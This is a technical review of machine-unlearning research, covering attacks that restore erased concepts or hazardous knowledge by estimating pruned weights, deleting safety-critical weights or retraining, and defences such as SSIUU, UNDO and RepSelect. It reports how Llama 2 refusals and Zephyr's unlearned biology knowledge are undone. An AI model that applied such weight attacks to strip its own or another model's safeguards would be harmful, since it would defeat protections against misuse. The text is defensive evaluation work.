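Trained weights are almost never exactly zero, so the zeros in a pruned matrix show which weights are missing. These positions might contain information about the concept, since the developer used it to choose them, but they are not enough to restore it. Restoring the weights' true magnitudes with random signs did not bring the objects back. The surviving weights provide most of the missing signs.

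Zeroing a weight therefore doesn't delete the information in it if its value can be estimated from the rest of the matrix. The toy model didn't allow for this because it had only one weight. An auditor who tested a pruned model only by deleting more weights might well conclude that the concept was gone.

As a defence, Zhang and colleagues suggest replacing the deleted weights with random noise instead of zeros. At moderate noise levels, the model generated the erased objects about as rarely as before. When they repeated the attack at two noise levels, it produced recognisable objects in 6% and 11% of images, compared with 54% when the deleted weights were left as zeros.

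The noise has to be wide enough to blend in with the ordinary weights. If 2% of a matrix's weights are replacements and their standard deviation is a thousandth of the ordinary weights', then by Zhang and colleagues' formula, 92% of the weights within two noise standard deviations of zero are replacements. An attacker could find them almost as easily as zeros. The 6% result comes from the lowest noise level, so the attack probably looked only for exact zeros, and one adapted to the defence might do better. Noise as wide as the ordinary weights would hide the positions completely, but Zhang and colleagues found that too much noise damages the model's other images.

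Zhang and colleagues also claim that the attack works however a developer alters the weights, provided the attacker knows which ones matter. Their evidence comes from Scissorhands and SalUn, two methods that find the important weights and then fine-tune them. Zhang and colleagues zeroed those weights instead, and the attack then raised recognition from 21% to 66% and 68%. This shows that the estimates work for weights chosen in other ways, but it doesn't test the attack on a fine-tuned model, where the attacker couldn't locate the altered weights by looking for zeros.

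Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker knows which concept is missing. In *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) show that the weight difference $\Delta W$ can also reveal the concept. They search a large vocabulary for the words whose internal representations best account for $\Delta W$. On models pruned with Chavhan and colleagues' method, they identified the exact set of erased objects every time when up to five were erased, and 94% of the time when ten were. However, the search requires the original weights, so an attacker who can run it doesn't need to estimate the missing ones.

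It is also unclear how well the restoration works when a developer prunes many concepts at once. In *Forget-It-All*, Deng, Hui and colleagues (2026) removed ten kinds of object together by deleting under 0.3% of the weights. A classifier then recognised the objects in 1.9% of images. They tested the model against hostile prompts but not against weight restoration. Pruning more weights leaves fewer from which to estimate the missing ones, but when so few are missing, the extra protection is probably small.

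### Language models

Nobody seems to have shown that this kind of restoration works on a language model. Zhang and colleagues tested only Stable Diffusion, and Sakai and Ichikawa's results for TinyLlama are a reason not to assume it would transfer.

The closest experiments each differ in an important way. *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation* (2025) improved a LLaMA-7B model with half its weights deleted, by adding estimates of the lost signal to the outputs of its attention heads. But the model had been pruned for compression, and the method restored general ability rather than unlearned knowledge. *TRACE* reconstructed unlearned texts from Llama-2-7B without using the forget set, reaching an overlap of 0.96 out of 1 with the originals. But that model had unlearned the texts through NPO, so it had no deleted weights to estimate.

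*Dissecting Language Models* (2024) used pruning to remove skills from language models (OPT, Galactica, Pythia and RoBERTa), deleting 2% of the feed-forward units at a time. Deleting whole hidden units empties entire rows and columns of the weight matrices. A low-rank fit can fill a gap only if some weights survive in the same row and column, so it can't recover these. In the three-by-three example, if the whole bottom row were missing, we couldn't tell which multiple of the pattern belonged there.

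Deleting whole units should therefore resist this particular attack, though it may do more harm to the model's other abilities because a unit can serve many purposes. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) notes that the effect of such pruning on a model's overall abilities is still unknown. The language models from which Orgad and colleagues deleted individual weights to reduce harmful answers would be better for testing the attack, because their deleted weights are scattered like those in Stable Diffusion.

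## Whether deeper unlearning leaves less to restore

If unlearning is fragile because it adds a small change that suppresses knowledge and leaves the weights that hold it intact, then changing those weights should make the knowledge harder to restore. Since 2025, several groups have built unlearning methods on this idea. Each method made knowledge harder to restore, at least in some settings, but nearly all the evidence comes from tests that retrain the model. None of the groups appears to have tested whether pruning its finished models or undoing a low-rank part of the edit brings the knowledge back.

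### Spurious unlearning neurons

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for the inhibitors themselves. (This is a different team from the Yang and colleagues who studied toxicity.) They call each number that an attention or feed-forward matrix outputs a "neuron". For a neuron with value $h$, the attribution score for the answer $y$ to question $x$ is

$$A=h\cdot\frac{\partial P(y|x)}{\partial h}.$$

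A positive score means the neuron supports the answer, and a negative score means the neuron opposes it. The score is the same kind of product as the pruning scores, but it uses values passing through the network instead of weights. A neuron has a different value at each word, so its positive influence is defined as its highest score across the question and its negative influence as its lowest.

They then compare two quantities, averaged over the forget set. Loss of positive influence is how far a neuron's highest score fell during unlearning, and growth of negative influence is how far its lowest score fell. Erasing knowledge should mainly cause loss of positive influence. They use the term "spurious unlearning neurons" for neurons that instead learn to oppose the answer.

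In Llama-3.2 3B, most of the common methods tested, including gradient difference, NPO and RMU, added more negative influence than they removed positive influence. Gradient difference reduced positive influence only in the last layers. The new inhibitors were mostly in the query and key parts of attention, which determine which words a head draws on. This fits the wrapper hypothesis from the counting models.

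However, the comparison is biased towards finding inhibitors. In the toy model, the storing unit adds 5 to the right answer's score, which gives that answer a probability of 98%. At that level, small changes to the score hardly affect the probability, so the unit's attribution is only 0.10. Training then adds an inhibitor of −6, which lowers the probability to 11% and makes it much more sensitive to the score. The storing unit's attribution rises to 0.49 although the unit hasn't changed, and the inhibitor's is −0.58.

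Suppose training had instead halved the storing unit to 2.5 and added an inhibitor of −3.5. The storing unit's attribution would still rise, to 0.24, so the method would show no loss of positive influence even though half the storage was gone. Yang and colleagues were surprised that positive influence increased after gradient difference. They interpret the increase as competition between the two kinds of neuron, but some of it could come from how the score is calculated.

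Another of their measurements doesn't have this problem. They used the model's intermediate layers to measure how often it preferred the right answer to a random wrong one. After gradient difference, it preferred the right answer only about 20% of the time in layers 18 to 27, while a model without the knowledge should prefer it 50% of the time. To avoid the right answer so consistently, the model has to retain something about it, much as the flipped version of the toy model does.

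### Penalising new inhibitors

Their remedy is SSIUU, short for "Suppressing Spurious Unlearning Neurons for Robust Unlearning". It adds a penalty to the gradient difference loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{GD}}+\lambda\sum_{i\in I^-}\left(A_i^{t}-A_i^{t-1}\right)^2,$$

where $A_i^t$ is the attribution score at training step $t$, and $I^-$ contains everything with a negative score. To save computing time, the penalty scores individual weights instead of neurons. Training can still weaken the weights that support an answer, but it pays a price for strengthening those that oppose it. Since the penalty compares each step only with the previous one, it slows the growth of inhibitors without ruling it out.

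The main test used FaithUn, a set of 664 three-option questions about 200 celebrities. Yang and colleagues made the model unlearn 5% of the questions until its accuracy on them fell to the guessing rate. They set aside the questions it still got right, retrained it on 10% or 30% of the ones it got wrong, and tested it on the rest of those. They also retrained it on 1,000 ordinary instructions instead. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2.

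| Method | Accuracy on other celebrities | Forgotten facts after retraining on 10% | After retraining on 30% | After ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 58.4% | 68.4% | 73.3% | 16.7% |
| Gradient difference | 81.0% | 48.1% | 54.8% | 33.3% |
| RMU | 77.8% | 52.6% | 75.5% | 14.3% |
| DPO | 81.5% | 31.6% | 46.7% | 15.3% |
| NPO | 77.6% | 18.3% | 18.8% | 18.6% |
| SSIUU | 84.7% | 14.8% | 14.3% | 13.3% |

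The original model scored 89.2% on the other celebrities. SSIUU is gradient difference plus the penalty, so comparing the two shows the penalty's effect. After retraining on 10% of the questions, accuracy was 48.1% with gradient difference and 14.8% with SSIUU, which also preserved more of the other knowledge. NPO, which had resisted pruning better than RMU or DPO in Zephyr, did almost as well as SSIUU here.

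These tests are tiny, however. Five percent of 664 is about 33 questions, and about 22 remain after setting aside the correct answers. Retraining on 10% of those uses about two questions and leaves about 20 for testing. Many of the percentages are consistent with this estimate because they match simple fractions of that size, such as 13/19 for gradient ascent. The gap between SSIUU and NPO is less than one question. SSIUU's gap with gradient difference is about seven questions, and the averages cover three runs, so that gap is probably real.

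It is also unclear what score would show that the knowledge was gone. The test includes only questions that the model had just answered wrongly, so a model that barely changed would stay near zero, while one that started guessing at random would score about 33%. SSIUU's 14.8% is below that rate, and gradient difference's 48.1% is only moderately above it. A model trained without these facts would have given a baseline, but none exists because celebrities appear throughout the original training text.

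Yang and colleagues didn't include a reference model in their tests on TOFU's fictitious authors, although one is feasible there. Retraining on 10% of the forget set raised the overlap with the correct answers from 17.8 to 31.8 (out of 100) after SSIUU, and from 19.3 to 45.4 after gradient difference. Llama-2-7B, a different model from the one they tested, scored about 36 on such questions before it had seen anything about the authors. SSIUU's 31.8 may therefore well represent no recovery of the facts.

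The strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, also matters. On FaithUn, a tenth of the chosen value left the model highly vulnerable to retraining, while ten times that value began to damage other knowledge. Yang and colleagues chose $\lambda$ after seeing how models withstood these same attacks, which probably makes SSIUU look somewhat better than it would in a fresh test.

The SSIUU paper shows that retraining on forgotten facts shifts the attribution scores a lot after gradient difference and very little after SSIUU, and concludes that retraining disrupts the spurious neurons that suppress the answers. But retraining also changes the rest of the network, and the paper never tests the conclusion by deleting those neurons. A direct test would switch off the neurons that gained the most negative influence, and separately switch off the same number of random ones. If the answers came back only when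 the chosen neurons were off, that would show those neurons were hiding them. Switching off the equivalent neurons after SSIUU should then restore much less.

### Distance from the original weights

A cruder way to change the weights that hold the knowledge is to change every weight in the network a lot. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) studied this in *From Dormant to Deleted*, using image classifiers small enough to retrain without the forget set. Their main experiments used ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They used 500 unusual pictures of airplanes as the forget set, because a network can usually classify a typical airplane picture without having trained on it.

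The retrained reference model classified about half of the unusual airplanes correctly, and further training on the retain set didn't change this. Several unlearned models also scored about 50% at first, but after the same further training, which included none of the forgotten pictures, their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. A test of whether an attacker can tell which pictures were in the training data had not revealed the problem. It was 51.6% accurate on one of these vulnerable models, where guessing gives 50%.

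Siddiqui and colleagues then measured how far each method had moved the weights, using the ordinary Euclidean distance

$$\lVert\theta_{\text{after}}-\theta_{\text{before}}\rVert_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\left(\theta_{\text{after},i}-\theta_{\text{before},i}\right)^2}.$$

The vulnerable methods had moved the weights only a little, and methods that moved them further generally resisted restoration better. A second test was whether accuracy stayed high along a straight line between the old weights and the new ones. It stayed high for SCRUB, one of the vulnerable methods, but dropped sharply between the original model and the retrained reference. Distance predicted resistance better than this drop did. One method designed to create such a drop did so but kept the weights fairly close to the original, and its resistance was weaker.

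They used this finding to design new methods. The simplest, weight distortion, adds random noise to every weight and then trains the network on the retain set to repair it. The table compares it with weight decay, an older approach that trains on the retain set while steadily shrinking the weights.

| Method | Passes through the data | Test accuracy after unlearning | Forgotten pictures after unlearning | Forgotten pictures after retraining on the retain set |
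|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 10 | 92.5% | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| Weight decay | 100 | 88.2% | 41.8% | 66.1% |
| Weight distortion | 1 | 84.5% | 43.5% | 61.1% |
| Weight distortion | 100 | 86.0% | 45.8% | 58.6% |

Weight distortion comes close to the reference model's 50%, but it lowers accuracy on new pictures by about eight points from roughly 94%. Retraining recovers about half of that loss. Unlearning with 100 passes has little point, since it took 2.5 hours and training the original model took 3. A single pass worked almost as well, so the method can be fast.

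Distance can't fully explain resistance. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with all their connections, may move the weights a long way but leaves every output the same. Setting one crucial weight to zero could erase a fact while moving the model very little. Distance probably predicts resistance here because random noise and strong weight decay damage the old structure as they move the weights, and the loss of test accuracy is consistent with that.

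A method that explicitly maximises distance was among the most resistant on ResNet-18 but became vulnerable on ResNet-34, which has nearly twice as many weights. Siddiqui and colleagues suspect this happened because they reused the ResNet-18 settings.

Besides retraining, the researchers tried rounding the weights to fewer bits, which restored nothing before the networks collapsed. Pruning appears in the study only as a way to unlearn, in a method that deleted a random 20% of the weights and then trained on the retain set. The study doesn't report testing whether deleting weights from an unlearned model restores its knowledge of the airplanes.

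### Moving the wanted abilities to new weights

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) went further and discarded the old weights. (This is not the Lee and colleagues of the GPT-2 study.) They first used an ordinary method to unlearn an ability from a teacher model. They then used distillation, training a student model with random starting weights to reproduce the teacher's output probabilities.

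The experiment that motivates this method is also some of the best evidence that you can't tell from a model's outputs whether knowledge is gone. The researchers trained a language model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and an oracle model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle on both languages until their outputs were practically the same. When both were retrained on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. A model trained from random weights to imitate the same oracle learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The same happened in a larger model trained to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

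The bilingual model had the best possible target for its outputs, yet its old weights still helped it relearn faster. Imperfect imitation therefore can't be the main reason unlearned models relearn quickly.

With real unlearning methods in place of the oracle, distillation always slowed relearning, and in some cases the student relearned nearly as slowly as a model that had never trained on the unwanted data. However, the teacher's quality limited the student's. In arithmetic, the teacher unlearned with RMU had 62% accuracy on the operations to keep and 6.8% on those to forget, compared with 80% and 1.3% for a teacher unlearned with a method that makes the model's answers as uncertain as possible. The RMU teacher's student was also less resistant to relearning.

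Training a student from nothing costs about as much as training the original model, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model,

$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength and $\alpha$ sets the overall damage. Distillation then repairs the student. More damage brought more resistance and needed more repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data for 60% to 80% of the computing cost. Developers would also have to label only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires labels for all of it.

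The trade-off was less favourable for hazardous knowledge. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, and tested it on WMDP. Their resources limited distillation to 300 million tokens, 0.015% of what Google had used for the original training. Shrinking all the weights by 25% before distillation lowered the final MMLU accuracy from 55% to 49%. Shrinking them by 60%, as in many of the smaller experiments, left it at 25%, the level of random guessing. At the milder setting, UNDO slowed relearning, but other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability. A developer with the original data could presumably repair more damage, although nobody has shown this at scale.

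### Changing the directions that relearning leaves alone

Unlearning may not need to discard the old weights if it can change parts of them that later training doesn't easily change back. Relearning quickly reverses changes along the dominant directions of the activations, so *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* proposes minor component unlearning (MCU), which removes the mean and the few strongest directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. Training then has to act on the weaker directions.

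The researchers unlearned WMDP questions from Llama-3.1-8B, retrained it on 80% of the forgotten facts and tested it on the other 20%, chosen to overlap as little as possible with the rest. The table gives the cybersecurity results. The base method, MLP breaking, trains feed-forward layers to produce outputs at right angles to their original ones. CIR is an earlier technique by Filip Sondej and Yushi Yang that filters dominant directions out of the gradient instead of the loss.

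| Method | MMLU | Cybersecurity after unlearning | After retraining | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 57.6% | – | – |
| MLP breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% | 94% |
| With MCU | 60.4% | 26.0% | 52.0% | 82% |
| With CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% | 45% |
| With both | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 18% |

Most of the improvement comes from CIR. MCU achieves little on its own but adds to CIR's effect. The recovery shares overstate MCU's contribution, because the model with CIR alone started below the 25% guessing rate and part of its rise was only a return to guessing. Adding MCU to CIR lowered accuracy after retraining from 37.2% to 31.6%. As a control, removing the same number of random directions from the loss gave 37.6%, no better than CIR alone, which supports the explanation in terms of dominant directions.

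*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) extends the gradient approach by running an SVD on the gradient from the forget set and shrinking its strongest 512 directions before each update. In Llama-3.1-8B, these directions corresponded to common words and broad topics such as viruses, while the weaker ones responded to narrow technical details. Of the change that an attacker's fine-tuning made within the directions they analysed, 34% was in the top 50. The share was 33% to 41% for the older unlearning methods and about 6% for RepSelect.

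Across three models and five forget sets, the reduction in the probability of unwanted answers that remained after retraining was 4 to 40 times as large with RepSelect as with the best of five older methods. MMLU accuracy stayed within one or two percent of the original, and a run took 5 to 20 minutes. The multiples are less impressive than they sound, because Sondej and colleagues stopped every method once it had changed the model's predictions on ordinary text by a small fixed amount. On hazardous biology, the older methods had barely unlearned anything by then, so even a small reduction by RepSelect would give a large ratio. The results on descriptions of animal abuse are more convincing, because the older methods matched RepSelect before retraining, and retraining then completely reversed their effect.

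To explain what makes unlearning last, Siddiqui and colleagues emphasise how far the weights move (weight distortion), while Sondej and colleagues, in their work on RepSelect, emphasise where the weights change. Sondej and colleagues' explanation seems closer to the truth for language models, since RepSelect resisted retraining with little disruption to the rest of the model, though a direct comparison would need to measure both on the same models.

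### What retraining can miss

The studies tested their unlearned models in the following ways.

| Study | Retraining data | Other tests of whether knowledge survived |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Part of the forget set, or ordinary instructions | Reading answers from intermediate layers |
| Siddiqui and colleagues | The retain set, with or without some forgotten pictures | Rounding the weights |
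| Lee and colleagues | Data from the unlearned domain | None; some runs shrank all weights by 5% before retraining |
| *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* | 80% of the forgotten facts | An attack on the representations, adapted to the method |
| Sondej and colleagues | Related facts, or harmless data | Rounding, examples in the prompt |

Retraining is usually a stronger test than pruning. In Zephyr, fine-tuning on five examples recovered more than pruning did in nearly every comparison. A model that resists heavy retraining would probably resist pruning too, except perhaps when the unlearning method avoids dominant directions. Such methods make their changes where an attacker's training has little effect, so the changes could be real removal or an inhibitor that ordinary training rarely touches. Pruning might disable an inhibitor that retraining would take very long to undo,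 because deleting a weight cancels its entire contribution at once. Sondej and colleagues tested an attacker who tried to exploit knowledge of how RepSelect chose its directions, and the attacker did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. This is some evidence for removal, but the attack was still a form of retraining, so it doesn't show whether pruning would work.

Pruning should restore nothing in a student that started from random weights, because the student never had the old mechanism. The distilled models and their oracles could therefore serve as controls for the pruning test. If deleting selected weights raised the score of a model that had never learned the answers, some of the recovery reported elsewhere would need another explanation.

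Only Samanta and colleagues tried to repair weights directly after both shallow and deeper suppression, and they used tiny networks. When they let the encoder change during suppression, the repair failed, even though some of the information remained.

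## What the cases share and what a small critical set proves

The table compares the seven main cases. Percentages in the fifth column are recovery shares unless it states otherwise.

| Study | What the model hid | Change | Size of the change | What came back | What the method used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Counting the letter *a* | Weights or rows deleted | One weight, or 5 to 15 rows | Over 60 points of accuracy from one weight | Correct answers to the old task |
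| Lee and colleagues | Toxic language in GPT-2 | Seven keys enlarged | 0.002% of weights | 102% | Labeled comments and the original model |
| Wei and colleagues | Answers that Llama 2 7B refused to give | Weights deleted, or ranks removed | 2.4% of weights, or up to 2.3% of ranks | Attack success rose from 0% to 92%, or to about 70% | Harmful prompts, refusals and ordinary answers |
| Łucki and colleagues | Hazardous biology in Zephyr-7B | Weights deleted | 0.9% (RMU), 2.0% (NPO), 2.4% (DPO) | 70%, 31% and 62% | Hazardous text and exam questions |
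| Two student projects | Invented authors in Llama 3 models | Smallest weights deleted | 20% of weights | 27% to 99% in one project, at most 42% in the other | Nothing |
| Zhong and Raghunathan | Hazardous biology in Zephyr-7B (RMU) | Directions of $\Delta W$ cancelled | Up to 60 directions | 77% | The original weights and ordinary conversations |
| Zhang and colleagues | Objects in Stable Diffusion | Deleted weights estimated | About 0.12% of weights | 54% | The positions of the zeros |

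The changes range from 0.002% to 20% of the weights, a factor of ten thousand. Only the last study and the two student projects used neither forget data nor the original weights. The results of the two student projects conflict.

A small critical set shows that the suppression is easy to break in one particular way, but this doesn't establish that the suppression is thin, meaning that it leaves the knowledge underneath mostly intact. Judging whether the knowledge survived requires looking at what comes back and where it came from.

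### Ordinary skills can also depend on very few weights

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, looked for the weights that hold a newly learned skill. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on 13 tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. They then copied some of the fine-tuned weights into the original model, which they call grafting:

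$$\theta_{\text{graft}}=\gamma\odot\theta_{\text{ft}}+(1-\gamma)\odot\theta_{\text{pre}}.$$

Here $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ are the weights before and after fine-tuning. The mask $\gamma$ has a 1 for each weight to copy and a 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. To find the mask, they started from the weights that had changed most and adjusted the selection over 100 training steps.

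Copying fewer than 8,500 weights, or 0.01% of the model, kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy on every task tested with the larger training sets. On one set of film reviews, accuracy was 92.4%, against 92.3% for the fully fine-tuned model. The 95% figure slightly overstates the result because it includes accuracy that guessing would give. On a balanced two-option task about whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 84.7%, which keeps 91% of the margin over guessing. Copying the same number of random weights, or of the weights that had changed most, worked much worse.

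Wei and colleagues proposed using the sparsity of the critical set to measure how brittle a model's safety is. By that measure, judging film reviews would be about 300 times as brittle as refusing harmful requests. The two results aren't fairly comparable, though, because Panigrahi and colleagues optimised their selection over many steps while Wei and colleagues ranked each weight once. Grafting also copies weights into a model instead of deleting them, so it shows that a few weights are enough to produce a skill, but not that the skill would disappear without them. Still, small sets of important weights are clearly not unique to suppression.

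The size of the set also depends on the training algorithm. The 0.01% result comes from a model trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. With AdamW, which is more common for language models, Panigrahi and colleagues found no sparse graft that worked well, although the two algorithms reach similar accuracy. Adding a small penalty on how far the weights moved made sparse grafts work. Two models could therefore refuse equally reliably but have critical sets of very different sizes.

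Low-rank changes raise the same problem, because Abro and Tahir found that a few strong parts of $\Delta W$ account for most of what a model learns in ordinary fine-tuning. A useful baseline would be to train the same model on a harmless new behavior, such as answering in rhyme, and measure how many weights or ranks it takes to undo it. If that also took about 1% of Zephyr's weights, we would learn little about unlearning from the 0.9% for RMU. None of the seven studies seems to include this comparison.

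Suppression still differs from the other cases because undoing it gives the model knowledge it seemed to lack. Undoing the training on film reviews only makes the model worse at film reviews, whereas deleting the right 0.9% of the RMU model's weights lets it answer about 300 more biology questions correctly. Setting weights to zero is unlikely to supply 300 separate facts, so most of them were probably still in the other 99.1%. The argument would be equally strong if the critical set were 5% of the model.

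### A critical set is not the whole mechanism

Safety and general ability are harder to separate within a network than the term "safety-critical weights" suggests. In Panigrahi and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on several tasks at once did use almost separate regions for them, with more overlap between similar tasks. But Ponkshe and colleagues had less success separating safety from mathematics when they tried filtering a fine-tuning update that mixed mathematics with 20% harmful examples. In Qwen2.5 3B, the unfiltered update raised accuracy on mathematics from 61% to 73% and a harmfulness rating from 1.47 to 1.99, on a scale from 1 to 5. When the filter covered half of the safety directions, about a third of the gain in mathematics and about two fifths of the rise in harmfulness remained.

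They also measured directly how much the leading directions of two updates overlap. If $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ hold $k_V$ and $k_W$ such directions, the overlap is

$$\frac{\lVert Q_V^{\top}Q_W\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_V,k_W)},$$

where the numerator is the sum of the squared entries of $Q_V^{\top}Q_W$. The result is 0 if the two sets are at right angles and 1 if they span the same space. Two random sets of 100 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.024. If safety had a region of its own, safety training and harmful fine-tuning should overlap most, since both change how safely the model behaves. They didn't. In models that had been through ordinary alignment training, the strongest overlap was between the updates for mathematics and for harmful answers. In models trained only on safe answers, it was between mathematics and safety.

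This is good evidence that the largest changes are shared, but the measure could easily miss a small safety component. If each update has 100 leading directions and the two share exactly one, that direction adds only 0.01 to the score. The same limitation applies to Ponkshe and colleagues' comparison of hidden states, where two sets of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with mathematics problems.

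Wei and colleagues separate safety from utility before deleting any weights. This works, since Llama 2 keeps its accuracy, especially after the low-rank changes. But the size of the critical set then depends on the cut-offs and on how much the two groups of weights overlap. For example, excluding the top 3% of weights for utility from the top 5% for safety could leave anywhere from 2% to 5% of the weights. Wei and colleagues searched over cut-offs from 0.1% to 90%, so their figure of 3% for the size of the set partly reflects which combinations they chose to report.

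More importantly, the remaining set is only the part of the safety mechanism that ordinary requests don't use. Suppose refusing depends on 100 weights, 90 of which also help with ordinary requests. Set difference would select the other ten, and deleting those might be enough to stop the refusals, even though the mechanism consists of all 100. Even a deep and complicated mechanism may have a small critical set, because a long chain of steps can fail when any one of them does.

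The tiny set of weights that Orgad and colleagues pruned, for example, does not show that the models knew little about harmful subjects. A critical set also may not be the only weak point, since fine-tuning undid Llama 2's refusals even when the critical weights were frozen.

### The choice of deletions can carry information

Deletion adds no new numbers to a network, but someone still has to choose which weights to delete, and that choice can contain a great deal of information. The number of bits needed to specify a fraction $f$ of $N$ weights is approximately

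$$N\left[-f\log_2 f-(1-f)\log_2(1-f)\right].$$

For 0.9% of 7 billion weights, the bracket is about 0.074 and the total is about $5\times10^8$ bits, or 65 megabytes. The correct letters for all 1,273 biology questions take only 2,546 bits, so the choice of which weights to delete could in principle encode them about 200,000 times over.

Choosing which weights to delete can substitute for training them. Zhou and colleagues took an untrained network with random weights, deleted some and left the rest unchanged. The network then recognised 80% of handwritten digits, where guessing would give 10%. They describe this deletion, called masking, as a form of training, because deleting a weight can move it in the direction training would have moved it. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reports a stronger result on small photographs in ten classes. As the random networks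 grew wider and deeper, their best subnetworks became as accurate as a network with trained weights.

The same can happen in language tasks. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) searched for masks that would let a random transformer translate. On a small translation benchmark, the best masked model scored 29.45 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. With pretrained word vectors and the rest of the weights still random, it reached 34.14, or 98% of the score of a small trained transformer. The random weights had never been trained on German, so pruning could not have revealed knowledge of German already stored in them.

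*Adapting by Pruning* (2021), which adapted the language model BERT to new tasks by deleting weights, offers a possible reply, though a weaker one than it seems. Shuffling the mask within each layer lowered performance, and replacing BERT's weights with new ones brought it close to random guessing, so the mask didn't contain the skill on its own. But a mask fitted to one random network would presumably also fail on another, even though neither network had learned anything.

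The better reply is that a mask can't contain more information about the answers than the data used to choose it, apart from what is already in the weights, even though it may have room for $5\times10^8$ bits. Magnitude pruning uses no data, so the only choice that could carry information is how much to prune. Trying 100 settings and keeping the one with the best test score adds at most $\log_2 100$, or about 7 bits. The experiments on random networks, by contrast, optimised the masks on labeled examples of the task.

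The Zephyr experiment falls in between, because Łucki and colleagues scored the weights on hazardous text but didn't train the mask to give correct answers. They list the hazardous text as helpful but not necessary for the method, and a run without it would be more convincing.

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* similarly objects that the optimised text Łucki and colleagues placed before each question could, in principle, contain the answers. A text of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits, and the paper estimates that supplying the answers to 55% of the biology questions would take about 1,430. But Łucki and colleagues had optimised the text on only six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits.

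The paper also tested the idea by training a small Llama model on the biology test until it had memorised the answers, then using that model and seven of the questions to optimise a text. Placing this text before the questions raised the accuracy of the ordinary model, which had not memorised the answers, from 39.9% to 53.8%. The paper concludes that prompts can inject knowledge. But a text optimised on only seven questions seems unlikely to hold the information for about 177 additional right answers, and it may instead have helped the model with multiple-choice questions in general. Either explanation is a problem for a recovery test, because accuracy rose in a model that had never unlearned anything.

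### Controls that would separate the explanations

Cao, Sanh and Rush (*Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, 2021) had already faced this problem when they used pruning to test what BERT knows about grammar. They searched for a subnetwork that could do a task, then repeated the search after resetting BERT's weights to random values. The table gives the subnetworks' scores out of 100. "Random layers" means that only the word vectors kept their trained values.

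| Task | Pruning, trained BERT | Pruning, random layers | Pruning, all random | Fine-tuning, all random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 | 84.4 |
| Sentence structure | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 | 74.5 |
| Names of people and places | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 | 70.1 |

The control, a network with random layers, scored 87.5 on parts of speech, so a score that high is not by itself evidence of knowledge of grammar. The result for sentence structure is much more convincing because the score was about 33 points lower with random layers. On all three tasks, a random network also learned less from pruning than from fine-tuning, which supports using pruning as a test.

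Cao and colleagues also limited how much information the mask could hold. They used one yes-or-no choice for each of BERT's 72 matrices, or 72 bits in total, and the subnetworks still did well on parts of speech and sentence structure. They also trained an output layer, so the mask wasn't the only trained part. Someone testing an unlearned model could limit the mask in a similar way by deleting whole units or blocks instead of individual weights, and report the number of bits along with the recovery share.

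For facts about invented authors, the procedure is easy to run on a model that never learned them, because a retrained reference model exists. No such model exists for hazardous biology, but a simple substitute is to test Zephyr on events after its training ended, which it could not have learned about. One could score its weights on text about those events, delete the highest-scoring weights and ask the model about the events. If accuracy rose, the deletions would be teaching the model or helping it guess.

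Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, developed a control based on held-out facts. They unlearn a set of facts, retrain the model on four fifths of them and test it on the rest. The facts must be independent, so that knowing the year the World Health Organization was founded, for example, doesn't help anyone guess the year of another event. If the held-out answers return, the retraining can't have taught them.

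The retraining experiments covered gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly in Llama 3 8B. Each run retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on a separate 157. For facts from the original training, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. That ratio includes correct guesses. If the original scored 70% on four-option questions, 88% of it would be 61.6%, or 81% of the margin over guessing. Even so, most of the knowledge had survived. Retraining also recovered most of the accuracy that the public RMU version of Zephyr had lost. This independently supports the pruning result on the same model, using a method that can't have supplied the answers.

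Deeb and Roger combined this with retraining a model that had never learned the facts, which were random birth years for invented people. The model's best accuracy on the held-out people was 31.2%, a little above the 25% expected from guessing. The difference is probably due in part to their reporting the best of several learning rates and stopping points.

Both controls are necessary because supposedly independent facts may not be independent. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* turned TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, into multiple-choice questions and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on some of them. Phi-1.5 predates the benchmark, so it could not have learned anything about these authors beforehand, yet its accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly. The questions must share patterns that make the right options easier to guess.

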